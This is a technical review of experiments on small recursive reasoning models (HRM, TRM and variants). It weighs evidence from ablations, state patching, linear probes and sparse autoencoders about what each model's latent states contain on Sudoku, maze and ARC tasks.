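TRM normally trains through all seven updates of a recursion process rather than just the last two, so the gradient can credit an early change to z_L for a correct z_H several updates later. This fits the view that z_L is working state, useful for its effect on later updates rather than for what it decodes to. The evidence is indirect, though, because a longer gradient could improve training whatever z_L holds. Jolicoeur-Martineau also found no benefit from training through only the last four updates instead of all seven.

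### A single state with fast and slow parts

Glass and colleagues tried to get rid of the second state without losing accuracy. Their model, STRM, has one state, s, and one update rule:

```
s ← (1 − a) · s + a · net(s + x)
```

The network receives a rescaled version of s, and the model then mixes the network's output into the old state. The rate a determines how much of the old state the output replaces. It differs across the 512 numbers, or channels, that the state holds for each position. In the fastest channel a is 1, so the new output replaces the old value completely. In the slowest it is 1/49, and the other channels lie in between. The formula gives the share of a channel's old value that remains:

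| Rate a | After 1 update | After 7 updates | After 21 updates (one outer step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1/7 | 86% | 34% | 4% |
| 1/49 | 98% | 87% | 65% |

The output layer and the halting head read only the slower half of the channels, so anything the network computes in the faster half can affect the answer only if a later update writes it into the slower half. During training, Glass and colleagues vary the rates randomly from puzzle to puzzle so that the model doesn't depend on their exact values.

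STRM has the same number of parameters as TRM and makes the same number of updates. At their best checkpoints, averaged over two training runs, STRM solves 92.1% of the Sudokus and TRM solves 88.3%. Glass and colleagues chose these checkpoints using some of the test puzzles, which slightly inflates both scores. Using the final weights avoids this bias but makes TRM look worse, because its accuracy falls late in training.

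| Model, with its final weights | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| STRM | 91.2% |
| STRM, output layer reads all channels | 86.9% |
| STRM, every channel at rate 1/7 | 81.9% |
| TRM | 77.3% |
| STRM, every channel at rate 1 | 55.0% |

With every rate set to 1, STRM becomes a plain single-state model much like the one Jolicoeur-Martineau tested. It solves more than 99% of its training puzzles but only 55.0% of the test puzzles. Rodrigues and Kang got similar test results, 51.4% and 48.4%, from two recurrent Transformers without HRM's hierarchy. Glass and colleagues conclude that TRM needs z_H mainly to prevent overfitting. They argue that the network has more difficulty memorizing the training puzzles because the answer reaches the output only through a state that changes slowly and late.

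This explanation differs from Jolicoeur-Martineau's, in which a single state has to hold both the draft answer and the working. The training score is evidence against a simple shortage of space, since the plain model evidently produces nearly all the training answers from one state. But it doesn't rule out her explanation, because a model that has memorized an answer may need little working to produce it.

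STRM removes the second state but keeps much of the division between answer and working. Glass and colleagues compare its slow channels to z_H and its fast ones to z_L. They base this comparison on the design, since their experiments measure accuracy rather than what the channels contain. The version whose output layer reads the whole state is more informative because it reserves no channels for the answer. Its two runs ended at 83.4% and 90.5% accuracy, so reserving channels seems to help, but a model can do about as well as TRM without doing so.

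On mazes, the two designs perform about equally, with STRM reaching 94.2% and TRM 94.5% at their best checkpoints. Both are well above TRM's published 85.3% because Glass and colleagues corrected the training data. A maze can have several shortest paths, and the benchmark uses a fixed rule to choose one. TRM's code rotated or mirrored the marked path together with the maze, which could produce a path that the rule wouldn't have chosen. Glass and colleagues instead applied the rule to each maze after transforming it.

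### Keeping a copy of an earlier state

In *Simple Recursive Model*, Qianli Liao and Tomaso Poggio suggest another explanation: z_H may help only because it changes less often than z_L and so gives the network access to older information. Their model, SRM, has one state and replaces z_H with a skip connection, a direct link from an earlier state to a later update. At the start of each outer step, SRM computes a context from its current state, z₀, and adds that context to every inner update in the step.

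Liao and Poggio call SRM's performance on Sudoku comparable to TRM's but, as Glass and colleagues point out, give no exact accuracy. A plot of the training runs shows the two models performing at roughly the same level. Ge and Liao report that performance drops substantially without the skip connections, but they don't give a number either. This is weaker evidence than the tests of STRM, and it covers only Sudoku.

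Ge and Liao say the skip connection from z₀ helps by keeping the model from drifting too far from the original problem. But z₀ is the state at the start of the current outer step, and after the first outer step, that is the state that produced the model's latest answer. The skip connection therefore also keeps the previous draft available while the state changes, as TRM's z_H does during its six low-level updates. SRM shows that the previous draft doesn't need its own continuously maintained state, but not that the model can do without access to that draft.

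A separate answer state seems useful but not necessary. It gives the network something stable to work from and shields the output layer from rapid changes, but slow channels can do both, and a copy of an earlier state can do at least the first. More computation may also compensate for the lack of a second state. The released *FPRM* model, which has a single state and iterates towards a fixed point, solves 94.2% of the Sudokus when allowed up to 35,000 iterations per puzzle, about 100 times TRM's usual budget. When Glass and colleagues retrained it under their own, smaller budget, it reached 71.1% at its best checkpoints, compared with TRM's 88.3%.

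## Removing the hierarchy or the outer steps: what accuracy depends on

STRM and SRM work on Sudoku with one state instead of TRM's two. Several groups have similarly trained versions of HRM without the hierarchy or with fewer outer steps and compared the scores.

"Hierarchy" here means HRM's separate networks and states, their different speeds, and the repeated updates within an outer step. Most of the tests remove all of these together but keep the outer steps. *One Model, Two Roles* (2026) describes what remains as a looped Transformer that refines a single state.

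The tests on ARC tasks and on Sudoku give fairly similar results for the hierarchy, but they differ on how much the outer steps contribute after training, so pooling them would be a mistake.

### Fewer outer steps on ARC-AGI-1

ARC Prize published its analysis of HRM in August 2025. It first tested the model on non-public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. HRM solved 32% of them, compared with the 41% that Wang and colleagues had claimed on public tasks. Konstantin Schürholt, a researcher at Ndea, then led experiments on versions of HRM retrained with parts changed.

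One experiment replaced HRM's two networks with an ordinary Transformer of about the same size, 27 million parameters, and kept everything else the same, including the outer steps and deep supervision. Without any tuning, the Transformer's accuracy came within about 5 percentage points of HRM's. The two models performed equally well with a single outer step. HRM was ahead with more outer steps, but its lead narrowed as the number grew. HRM does more computation per outer step, which ARC Prize thinks may explain part of the lead.

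HRM and the Transformer tied at one outer step, although HRM makes six inner updates in that step and the Transformer makes one pass. The inner repetition therefore gave HRM no visible advantage by itself. The number of inner updates did matter somewhat, since HRM did worse when ARC Prize raised or lowered it.

The number of outer steps had a much larger effect. ARC Prize varied the maximum used in training and ran the model for the full number at test time. Going from one outer step to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Learned halting made little difference. A model with a fixed 16 steps came within a few points of one that could stop early.

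Jolicoeur-Martineau summarizes these findings as a rise in accuracy from 19% to 39% through deep supervision and from 35.7% to 39.0% through the hierarchy. ARC Prize describes the same effects more roughly, as a doubling and a gap of about 5 points, so the two accounts are compatible. The gain from the hierarchy would be about 13 of the 400 evaluation tasks. Attributing the larger gain to deep supervision is partly an interpretation, because each extra outer step both lets the model revise its answer again and gives the training program another answer to score.

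A further experiment by ARC Prize helps separate these effects. It ran a model trained with up to 16 outer steps for 1, 4, 8 or 16 steps. After one step, the model scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one step. The later steps added much less. If we combine this with the 19% and 39% above, the fully trained model would reach about 34% with its first answer, before any revision.

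On ARC, then, the outer steps help mainly by producing better weights, though it isn't clear why. Both models learn to give the right answer at the first step, so the advantage must come from also training on later steps. Perhaps the network benefits from having to find the answer from a wider range of starting states.

### TRM's early answers on ARC-AGI-1

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, found a similar pattern in TRM. They took the trained model that ARC Prize had released for verifying TRM's results and decoded its answers after increasing numbers of steps. It solved 38.25% of the tasks after the first step and 40.50% after the fourth, a gain of nine tasks out of 400. Running it for up to six steps brought no further change. They conclude that the model behaves like "a single-pass system with limited iterative correction", but limit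 the claim to this trained model on this benchmark.

I'm cautious about the word "step" here because Roye-Azar and colleagues count latent cycles. This model had four in training, and the strongest published version had six. Those numbers fit TRM's low-level updates within a recursion process, not its 16 outer steps. The paper doesn't specify how many outer steps the model ran at each depth. If it ran all 16 every time, the answer after the "first step" already depended on a lot of repeated computation.

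Voting also makes the result harder to interpret. At each depth, the model was run on 1,000 altered versions of every task, for example with the colors swapped or the grid rotated, and only the most common answer counted. A single run on the original version solves 29.25% of the tasks, and voting raises this to 40.00%. The most common answer can be right even when many runs are wrong, so single runs might improve more with depth than the vote does.

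### Why ARC may need fewer steps at test time

As ARC Prize explains, HRM receives one input grid per run on an ARC task, along with an identifier for the task, which it looks up in a table of learned vectors. It never receives the task's worked examples together in a run. Training includes the worked examples from the test tasks, but not their test answers. Much of the work of finding each task's rule therefore happens during training, as the weights and vectors change.

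Two experiments support this. ARC Prize retrained HRM using only the examples from the evaluation tasks, leaving out 560 other tasks, and the model still scored 31%, compared with 41% originally. Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced TRM's task identifiers with a blank or random one, and accuracy fell from 40% to zero.

In Sudoku, unlike ARC, the rules are always the same, but more than fifty blank cells constrain one another, and the model gets no identifier specific to the grid. It's plausible that applying a known rule to an ARC grid takes one or two passes while solving a hard Sudoku takes many. The small gain from later steps on ARC is therefore poor evidence about what later steps do on Sudoku.

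Shakhvalieva and colleagues measured both kinds of task in one study, using a network without recurrence as a control.

| Benchmark | No recurrence | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 18.3% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Maze-Hard | 8.0% | 71.1% | 80.0% |
| ARC-AGI-1, one attempt | 30.8% | 32.0% | 40.0% |
| ARC-AGI-1, two attempts | 33.5% | 40.3% | 44.6% |

The control is about one point behind HRM on ARC-AGI-1 with one attempt, 32 points behind on Sudoku, and 63 points behind on mazes. Shakhvalieva and colleagues write that they retrained all of these models in their own code. But TRM's 87.4% and both two-attempt ARC scores exactly match the published results, so I suspect some of the numbers come from the original papers. A difference in training could explain a few points, but hardly the gaps on Sudoku and mazes.

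More steps at test time also help far more on Sudoku. Glass and colleagues trained their single-state STRM with up to 16 outer steps, then tested the same weights with different numbers of steps. The model solved 85.1% of the Sudokus with 8 steps, 91.2% with 16, 94.8% with 32 and 96.7% with 64.

### Sudoku without the second state

Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed HRM's high-level module and doubled the low-level one from four layers to eight. The resulting model has one state and updates it once per outer step:

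```
HRM, one outer step:    6 updates × 4 layers = 24 layers
flat version:           1 update  × 8 layers =  8 layers
```

On Sudoku, the flat version did as well as HRM or slightly better. It also ran faster, taking 1 hour 48 minutes where HRM took 4 hours 21 minutes on the same type of processor. The accuracy results are a plot over the course of training, with no final scores, so it's hard to judge how close the match is. The comparison doesn't cover mazes.

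Wang and colleagues use two modules because each high-level update is supposed to restart a low-level state that would otherwise settle, a rationale Ge and Liao discuss in their later essay. The flat version has no high-level update, so if early settling were the main obstacle, it should have stalled and scored worse.

There are two ways to explain why it didn't. The flat state may keep moving for as long as necessary, or it may settle early on many puzzles, but at the right answer. The scores are compatible with both, and choosing between them would require measuring how the flat model's state moves. Ge and Liao conclude that the hierarchy "isn't load-bearing" and that repeated refinement is what matters. The claim about the hierarchy follows from the comparison, but the claim about refinement needs a comparison with a model that doesn't repeat, and the flat version still runs for many outer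 steps.

Ge and colleagues also examined when HRM should stop. At test time, they let HRM's halting head, which normally acts only in training, end each run once its output passed a threshold. Varying the threshold didn't improve accuracy, which was highest when every puzzle ran for the maximum number of steps. Yet HRM finished some puzzles after only two to four steps, which made the researchers wonder whether it is "genuinely recurrent" or works like a very deep ordinary network.

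I don't think these are real alternatives, because a recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps is a very deep network whose layers repeat. The important question is how a run uses that depth, and we can't answer it from the accuracy at each step.

They also compare HRM's training to that of consistency models, image generators that learn to turn a noisy picture directly into a clean one, whatever the amount of noise. HRM likewise learns to go from any intermediate state directly to the full solution, but its intermediate states come from the model itself rather than from added noise. The comparison makes the very short runs less surprising, because HRM is trained to produce the whole answer at every outer step. It doesn't explain why other puzzles need many more steps.

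### Sudoku without repeated refinement

Rodrigues and Kang make the missing comparison with models that don't refine their answers. They trained four alternatives to HRM, each with 25 to 28 million parameters, on the same 1,000 Sudokus and their shuffled variants.

The Recurrent Transformer applies eight layers to a single state 16 times. The Universal Transformer is a similar single-state model that shares its weights more widely. The Plain Transformer passes the puzzle through eight layers once and outputs an answer. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), an older type of recurrent network, processes the puzzle one element at a time and updates a memory as it goes, instead of repeatedly revising a draft of the whole grid.

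The table gives the best results that each reached on 500 test puzzles.

| Model | Passes over the whole puzzle | Cells correct | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent Transformer | 16 | 81.4% | 51.4% |
| Universal Transformer | 16 | 80.7% | 48.4% |
| Plain Transformer | 1 | 61.9% | 0.4% |
| GRU | 1 | 49.6% | 0.0% |

HRM and the two refining models improve over the 16 steps. The other two models each produce only one answer, with more than 30 wrong cells on average. Because the curves are averages, they can't show whether individual runs improve gradually.

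Rodrigues and Kang report that the Recurrent Transformer slightly outperforms HRM on whole puzzles, but the evidence for a real lead is weak. With 500 puzzles, chance alone can move a score near 50% by about four points in either direction. HRM's published score of 55.0% on the full test set would put HRM ahead, but in another of Rodrigues and Kang's experiments it solved 93 of 200 puzzles, or 46.5%.

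The choice of checkpoint affects accuracy even more. The Recurrent Transformer solved 34.4% of the puzzles after its second epoch of training, 51.4% after its fourth and 32.6% after its fifth. The Universal Transformer fell from 48.4% to 9.6% within two epochs. Rodrigues and Kang chose each model's best checkpoint by its accuracy on the same 500 puzzles, which favors the models they trained over HRM, which they didn't retrain. The safest reading is that a single-state model can reach roughly HRM's accuracy, at least at some point in its training.

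The gap between models with and without refinement is far too large for such doubts to matter, but its cause is less certain. Sixteen passes through eight layers amount to 128 layers of processing, while the Plain Transformer has only eight. Ge and Liao point to Wang and colleagues' finding that more depth helps and more width doesn't, so the Plain Transformer may fail mostly because it is shallow. The obvious control would be a one-pass network with 128 separate layers, but it would have roughly 16 times as many parameters and could more easily memorize the training puzzles.

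The GRU doesn't resolve this either. It shows that not every kind of recurrence is enough, but it also differs from the Transformers in other ways and does worse than the one-pass Transformer. Shakhvalieva and colleagues' control also did much better than the Plain Transformer, solving 18.3% of the Sudokus against 0.4%. Unlike Rodrigues and Kang, they didn't add shuffled copies of their training puzzles, and other training differences may have contributed. Both studies find that refinement has a large benefit, but its size evidently depends on the training setup.

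### A part can be unnecessary and still be in use

These comparisons are strong evidence that a model can match HRM's accuracy on Sudoku without its hierarchy, but weaker evidence that a hierarchy could never help. HRM and the flat models all solve around half of the puzzles, while TRM solves far more and does worse with one state than with two. Something else may be limiting both HRM and the flat models, masking a benefit that a hierarchy would bring to a better-trained model.

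One possible explanation is that HRM may gain little from its extra inner updates because its training makes poor use of them. The one-step gradient gives the first four of its six inner updates no direct training signal. The flat version has only one update per outer step, so the gradient can cover the whole step. TRM's accuracy drops sharply with the one-step gradient, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

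Equal scores also don't show how a trained HRM works, because the flat models and HRM are different networks that learned different weights. A flat model might keep its draft answer and its working in one state, while HRM splits them between two. Both could then solve the same share of puzzles, even though removing either state from the trained HRM would ruin its answers. Alternatively, HRM could store much the same information in both states.

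The same caution applies to planning. If z_H held a plan, a flat model that matched HRM might have learned to plan within its single state, or to solve puzzles without planning. The match does remove one argument for a planner, that HRM's performance would be hard to explain without one. More specific conclusions require altering the trained model's states. Rodrigues and Kang did this on Sudoku and found that zeroing either state throughout a run made HRM considerably less accurate, so the trained model depends on both.

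## Changing and probing HRM's states on Sudoku

Rodrigues and Kang altered HRM's states partway through Sudoku runs. They ran the released model, without retraining it, for all 16 outer steps (numbered 0 to 15) on 1,000 test puzzles, and compared each altered run with a normal run on the same puzzle. The normal runs get 81.8% of the cells right, while copying the clues and guessing the remaining cells at random would get about 40%. The losses and gains below are in percentage points of cell accuracy, so a loss of 10 points means about eight more wrong cells per puzzle.

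### Replacing a state with zeros

State ablation sets a state to all zeros and lets the run continue. If z_H holds a plan that the low-level updates carry out, ablating it early should do the most harm, because all the later work depends on it, whereas if z_H holds a draft that improves from step to step, late ablation should be worse, because more work is lost and fewer steps remain to redo it.

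| State set to zero | At every step | At step 0 only | At step 12 only | At step 15 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z_H | −19.3 | −6.8 | −13.0 | −26.0 |
| z_L | −19.3 | – | −0.3 | loss of at most 1 |

Ablating z_H causes larger losses towards the end of the run, as we'd expect if z_H holds a draft of the solution. But the output layer takes the answer from z_H, so late ablation would cause large losses whatever else z_H contained. We'd see the same pattern if z_H were used for planning and also held the draft.

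The zeroing most likely happens at the start of an outer step, before the six inner updates. It can't come after the last update, because the output layer would then give the same digit in every cell and accuracy at step 15 would drop to 11%, whereas the model still reaches 55.8%.

If so, the result for step 0 is a useful control, because z_H starts with the same fixed values for every puzzle and setting them to zero destroys no information about the puzzle. The score still falls by 6.8 points, even though the model has the whole run to recover. Part of the harm from any ablation may therefore come from giving the network an input unlike any in its training, rather than from losing the information in the state.

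Surprisingly, zeroing z_H once, at step 15, does more harm than zeroing it at every step. In both cases z_H is zero when step 15 begins and the same six updates follow, so the two runs can differ only in z_L. When z_H is zeroed only once, z_L has developed over 15 steps alongside a full draft in z_H, which is then removed. Zeroing z_H at every step may do less harm because z_L, developing without that draft, comes to hold more of what the last step needs, or just because it is a better match for a zeroed z_H.

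A single late ablation also leaves the model less time for repair. An ablation at step 12 leaves three more outer steps, and the loss is half as large as with an ablation at step 15.

### Freezing a state

In the next experiment, Rodrigues and Kang froze one state after a certain step and let the other keep changing. Freezing z_H near the beginning lowers the score by 9.1 points, while freezing it from step 4 onward lowers the score by 2.0. The paper's text gives the earlier starting point as step 1, but a figure caption gives it as step 0.

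They interpret this as evidence that z_H gradually accumulates the solution. But the output layer reads only z_H, so freezing z_H also freezes the answer, which is the same as ending the run early. The drops in accuracy therefore only reflect how accuracy grows with the number of steps. That growth is fast at first, with HRM getting about 73% of the cells right within the first step or two and about 80% by step 4.

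In the ablation that resets z_H to zero at every step, HRM ends with 62.5% of the cells right, ten percentage points below its answer at the start of a normal run. The later steps therefore make the answer worse when they have no draft to build on.

Freezing z_L is more informative, because z_H keeps changing and the answer can still improve. Freezing it barely lowers accuracy at any step tested, and freezing it from step 4 raises accuracy by 0.2 points. But zeroing z_L at every step lowers accuracy by 19.3 points. The network apparently needs realistic values in z_L, but they don't have to be up to date.

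This is evidence that HRM doesn't rely on z_L to store the record that backtracking requires, because an outdated record should have hurt performance. The record could still be in z_H, and z_L could still do essential work within an outer step, if its four updates there continue as usual and only the value carried between outer steps stays fixed. That would fit Rodrigues and Kang's description of z_L on Sudoku as a transient working state.

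### Moving z_H to another step

If z_H holds a draft that improves over the run, replacing an early z_H with a later one should help, and the reverse swap should hurt. If z_H instead held instructions for the current stage, inserting a state from the end of the run at step 2 could hurt performance.

| z_H copied from | Into step | Change |
|---|---|---|
| step 9 | 2 | +0.8 |
| step 12 | 2 | +0.7 |
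| step 15 | 2 | +0.6 |
| step 10 | 13 | −0.2 |
| step 10 | 14 | −0.5 |
| step 10 | 15 | −0.6 |

The effects have the signs expected if the model refines its answer, and Rodrigues and Kang conclude that this refinement is monotonic, with later states improving on earlier ones. The effects are too small to show that it is monotonic. If it were, later donor states should have helped more, but the gains across the three donor states fall slightly, from 0.8 for step 9 to 0.6 for step 15.

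It's also unclear what kind of improvement the gains represent. Copying the state from step 15 into step 2 lets the model continue from its final draft for about 13 more steps. A gain of 0.8 points is about two-thirds of a cell per puzzle. That could mean a small correction in most puzzles, which would support gradual refinement, but it could equally mean that 22 of the 1,000 puzzles went from thirty wrong cells to none, which would fit guessing better.

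### Moving a state to another puzzle

Patching between puzzles has by far the largest effects. For 250 pairs of puzzles, Rodrigues and Kang replaced one puzzle's state at a given step with the other's state from the same step. The network still received the original puzzle's clues. Without patching, it got 78.3% of the cells right on these puzzles.

| State taken from the other puzzle | At step 4 | At step 15 |
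|---|---|---|
| z_H | −60.6 | −66.7 |
| z_L | −2.3 | −0.1 |

Patching z_H at step 15 leaves only 11.6% of the cells matching the correct solution. Two unrelated Sudoku solutions agree in about one cell in nine (11.1%), so nothing of the original answer remains. Rodrigues and Kang report that the output shifts towards the other puzzle and partly overwrites the clues, but the scores suggest that it overwrites most of them. Clues fill about a third of the grid in the two puzzles decoded in earlier papers, so a model that kept its clues and got everything else wrong would still score about 30%.

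z_H evidently carries the digits themselves. If it held only a plan in the narrow sense, such as an instruction to work on the middle box next, moving it to another puzzle might send the model to the wrong box, but the model would still have to get the digits from that puzzle's own clues. Rodrigues and Kang call z_H a "dynamic plan" in a figure caption and a solution state in the text, and the second term fits the evidence much better. z_H may hold a plan as well as a draft solution, but the patch moves everything at once and can't separate them.

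The result at step 4 counts against a simple account of refinement, in which the model keeps checking its draft against the clues. Such a model should correct the borrowed draft, because eleven outer steps remain after the patch and the correct clues enter every low-level update. HRM instead ends with 17.7% of the cells right. Emptying z_H, which leaves the model with no draft, does far less damage than giving it a wrong one, even when done at step 12.

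Rodrigues and Kang found a different division between the two states on mazes, where z_L carries more of the route, so the Sudoku results don't describe HRM in general.

### What the probes could read

Ablation and patching act on whole states, so Rodrigues and Kang trained linear probes to find out in more detail what the states contain. Each probe multiplies the 512 numbers for one cell by learned weights and predicts a property of that cell from the sum. They trained the probes on 32,400 cells and tested them on 8,100 others, repeating this five times for each property.

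| Property of the cell | z_H, step 0 | z_H, step 15 | z_L, step 0 | z_L, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which digit it holds | 98.5% | 98.9% | 63.6% | 90.9% |
| Whether it is a clue | 99.6% | 97.2% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Whether its digit is correct | 71.3% | 82.5% | 67.7% | 83.3% |
| Whether its digit repeats in the row | 74.1% | 88.3% | 71.4% | 88.2% |
| Whether its digit repeats in the column | 74.1% | 87.8% | 70.9% | 87.6% |
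| Whether its digit repeats in the box | 74.0% | 87.5% | 70.3% | 87.1% |

Rodrigues and Kang conclude from the last four rows that HRM's states contain information about Sudoku's constraints, and that this information becomes easier to read as the run goes on.

These accuracies mean little without a base rate, the accuracy of a classifier that ignores the state and always gives the more common answer. If 90% of cells break no rule, a classifier that always answers "breaks no rule" is right 90% of the time. The appendix defines each property but gives no base rates.

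At step 15, HRM gets about 82% of the cells right, so a correctness probe that always answered "correct" would be right about 82% of the time. The actual probes score 82.5% and 83.3%, and their results vary by more than a point between training runs. At the start of a solving run, when HRM has about 73% of the cells right, they score 71.3% and 67.7%. The probes seem to have learned almost nothing about which cells are wrong, and their improvement over the run mostly reflects the growing share of correct cells.

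The base rate for rule violations is a rough estimate. In the Sudoku run that Wang and colleagues decoded, the first grid had 28 wrong cells and 39 repeats, or about 13 each for rows, columns and boxes. Thirteen repeats in rows would involve roughly 15 to 26 of the 81 cells. HRM fails on about half of its puzzles. If its final grids for those puzzles have a similar number of repeats, between 9% and 16% of all cells repeat a digit in their row, and always answering "no" would be right 84% to 91% of the time. The probes' 88% accuracy is in the middle of this range, so it doesn't show that they found real information about violations, though they may have.

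The maze probes have the same problem. A probe on z_H predicts whether HRM's final route is valid with 95.7% accuracy, but about 93% of the routes are valid. The probe predicts whether HRM's solution is exactly correct with 77.5% accuracy, but HRM solves 74.5% of the mazes exactly.

The probes' learned weights are better evidence that they found something. Each probe's 512 weights define a direction in the state space, and the cosine between two directions measures how similar they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The row, column and box probes trained on z_H at step 15 have an average cosine of 0.95, where random directions would give about 0.04. The correctness probe points partly the opposite way, with a cosine of −0.33. But two row probes from different training runs have a cosine of only about 0.71, so a row probe is more like the column probe from its own run than like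 a row probe from another run. The three probes probably respond to one general sign that something is wrong, and they give no indication that the state records which rule is broken.

The first row of the table may be the most useful. Rodrigues and Kang define its property as the digit "currently encoded" in the cell, with 0 for a blank, and group it with information that comes directly from the puzzle. That grouping seems inconsistent with the 63.6% score for z_L. About two-thirds of the input cells are blank, and a probe can identify them perfectly from z_L, so a probe for the input digit should score above 63.6% just by getting the blanks right. The target is more likely the digit in HRM's current draft.

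In that case, a linear probe can also read most of the draft from z_L by the end of the run. The same may be true of TRM's z_L, which looked useless when decoded through the output layer. But HRM makes poor use of the copy in its z_L. With z_H set to zero at the start of step 15 and z_L intact, HRM gets only 55.8% of the cells right.

### Removing the directions that the probes found

A property can be readable from a state without having any effect on the answer. Rodrigues and Kang therefore removed each probe's direction from the state and let the run continue:

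```
z ← z − (z · w) w        w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1
```

For example, if z is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The part of z at right angles to w stays the same. As a control, the researchers removed random directions in the same way. Both kinds of removal changed the accuracy very little, and removing the probes' directions had no more effect than removing random ones.

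Rodrigues and Kang conclude that these directions have no special causal role. The experiment shows that HRM doesn't depend on any one of them, but it is weaker evidence about whether HRM uses the information, because a property can be readable along several directions at once. For example, two row probes have a cosine of 0.71, so removing the direction of one leaves about 70% of the length of the other, and a newly trained probe might read violations nearly as well as before. One direction is also a very small part of a state with 512 dimensions per cell. If removing any single direction has almost no effect, the experiment could hardly distinguish the probes' directions from others.

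The probe results are also weak. If the correctness probe does no better than the base rate, its direction may have little to do with correctness, and removing that direction doesn't test whether HRM keeps track of its errors.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes can find only properties that a researcher thinks of in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to divide a state into meaningful parts without being given a list. It has a dictionary of directions, called features, usually many more than the state has dimensions. An encoder determines how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder rebuilds the state by adding up the active features:

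```
f = max(0, A·z + a)                 the activation of each feature
ẑ = B·f + b                         the rebuilt state
loss = |z − ẑ|² + λ · (sum of f)
```

In this standard form, the first part of the loss penalizes errors in the rebuilt state and the second penalizes activation, so most features stay at zero for any given state. Suppose a state with two numbers is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could use the first two features with activations 3 and 4, or the third alone with activation 5. Both options rebuild the state exactly, but training favors the third feature alone because the total activation is 5 instead of 7. Researchers hope that features found this way correspond to things the network represents, such as "this cell repeats a digit".

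Rodrigues and Kang trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on HRM's states. During a run, they encoded the state, set either the largest activations or the same number chosen at random to zero, rebuilt the state from the rest and let the model continue. If HRM's computation depended on a few strong features, removing those should do much more harm than removing random ones.

| Features removed | Largest activations | Random |
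|---|---|---|
| 16 | −3.08 | −2.13 |
| 32 | −12.12 | −12.37 |
| 50 | −3.63 | −3.42 |
| 64 | −3.92 | −4.44 |

The main comparison removes 50 features and tests 300 puzzles. Removing the 50 strongest lowers accuracy by 3.63 points, and removing 50 random ones lowers it by 3.40 (3.42 in the paper's appendix), a difference that could easily be chance. The strongest features matter clearly more than random ones only when 16 are removed. Mazes show no advantage for the strongest 50 either, since removing them lowers accuracy by 2.99 points, compared with 3.35 for random ones. On ARC tasks, the two removals raise accuracy by 1.27 and 1.28 points.

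Rodrigues and Kang infer from this pattern that HRM spreads its computation across the whole state. Errors from the autoencoder could be a simpler explanation. It rebuilds a state imperfectly, and the model has to continue from the rebuilt version even when no feature is removed, so these errors would affect both conditions equally. Measuring them requires a control that encodes and decodes the state without removing anything, and Rodrigues and Kang report none.

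This explanation is quite likely, partly because most of the dictionary is rarely or never used. Of the 2,048 features, 704 are never active and another 1,095 are active less than 0.1% of the time, so 50 features drawn at random from the whole dictionary would include only about six that are active more often than that. Removing those 50 would be unlikely to do as much harm as removing the 50 strongest unless most of the harm came from rebuilding the state.

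The other is the result for 32 features. Removing the top 32 lowers the score by 12 points, yet removing the top 50, which should include the same 32, lowers it by fewer than 4. Removing random features produces the same jump. Something other than the choice of features must have differed between these tests, and its effect was larger than any the experiment was designed to measure.

### The check with full backpropagation

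HRM's one-step gradient directly trains only the last two of the six inner updates. Rodrigues and Kang wondered whether this prevents compact features from forming. They trained two new HRMs with the same data and random seed, one with the one-step gradient and one with backpropagation through all the updates of an outer step, and repeated the autoencoder experiment on 200 puzzles.

| Training method | Top 50 removed | Random 50 removed |
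|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient | −1.59 | −1.37 |
| Full backpropagation within each step | −29.64 | −29.63 |

The strongest features have no advantage in either model, so Rodrigues and Kang rule out the one-step gradient as the reason for this. They also write that full backpropagation makes the model depend more on the features as a whole.

The drop in the second row looks more like a failure to rebuild the state. Two different sets of 50 features both lead to drops of nearly 30 points, which differ by only 0.01. If the rebuilt state were accurate and the drop came from the missing features, the choice of features should have made at least some difference. That choice would hardly matter if the rebuilt state were already bad enough to ruin the run, so the check can't tell us whether better training leads to compact features.

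### Ranking features by how active they are

Even with an accurate autoencoder, the strongest features are not necessarily the most important. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) examined 20 sparse autoencoders of four types. In three of the types, features that were active less often were more likely to have a causal effect. The fourth type showed the opposite, because it keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations. These results concern how often features are active rather than how strongly, but they are a reason to be cautious about using either as a measure of importance.

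A single direction can also dominate a ranking. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that in the language model GPT-2, a small group of features aligned with one dominant direction distorted a list of the 50 most important features. Removing a listed feature increased the model's prediction error by 0.0966 on average, or by 0.0130 when that group was left out.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a paper on robot-control models, tests whether highly active features are important by comparing them with random features that are known to be active. A similar comparison would make the HRM results much easier to interpret. Rodrigues and Kang suggest ranking features by their estimated effect on the answer. In the abstract they submitted to ICML, they promise to explain why standard tools "fail to understand HRM". That is a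 safer description of the outcome than the claim that HRM's computation is distributed.

Rodrigues and Kang also looked for features with a recognizable meaning by correlating each feature's activation with properties of the cell. Two of these properties came from elementary solving rules. A cell is a naked single if only one digit is possible there, and a hidden single if it is the only place in its row, column or box where some digit can go. They counted a feature as specialized if its strongest correlation was more than twice its next strongest, and no feature met this criterion. The feature with the highest correlation had a correlation of 0.41 with box violations, but 0.40 with another property. None of the 14 most specialized features correlated most strongly with naked or hidden singles.

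### How far a disturbance spreads

If z_H directed the overall strategy and z_L handled the details, changing one cell of z_H should affect the grid more widely than changing one cell of z_L. Miyanishi and Morimura tested this in the released HRM and TRM models. They added random noise to the state of a single cell, strong enough to noticeably disturb that cell's own prediction, and recorded how much every cell's state changed. They measured locality as the share of the total change that fell within the disturbed cell's 3×3 box, which would be 11.1% if the change were spread evenly over the grid.

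| Model, on 30 Sudokus | Within z_L | Within z_H | From z_H to z_H in a later cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 37.1% | 37.4% | 33.8% |
| TRM | 15.4% | 19.3% | 21.0% |

In HRM, changes to the high-level state z_H and the low-level state z_L hardly differ in how local they stay. In TRM, changes to z_H stay slightly more local than changes to z_L. Neither result fits the idea that z_H is global and z_L is local.

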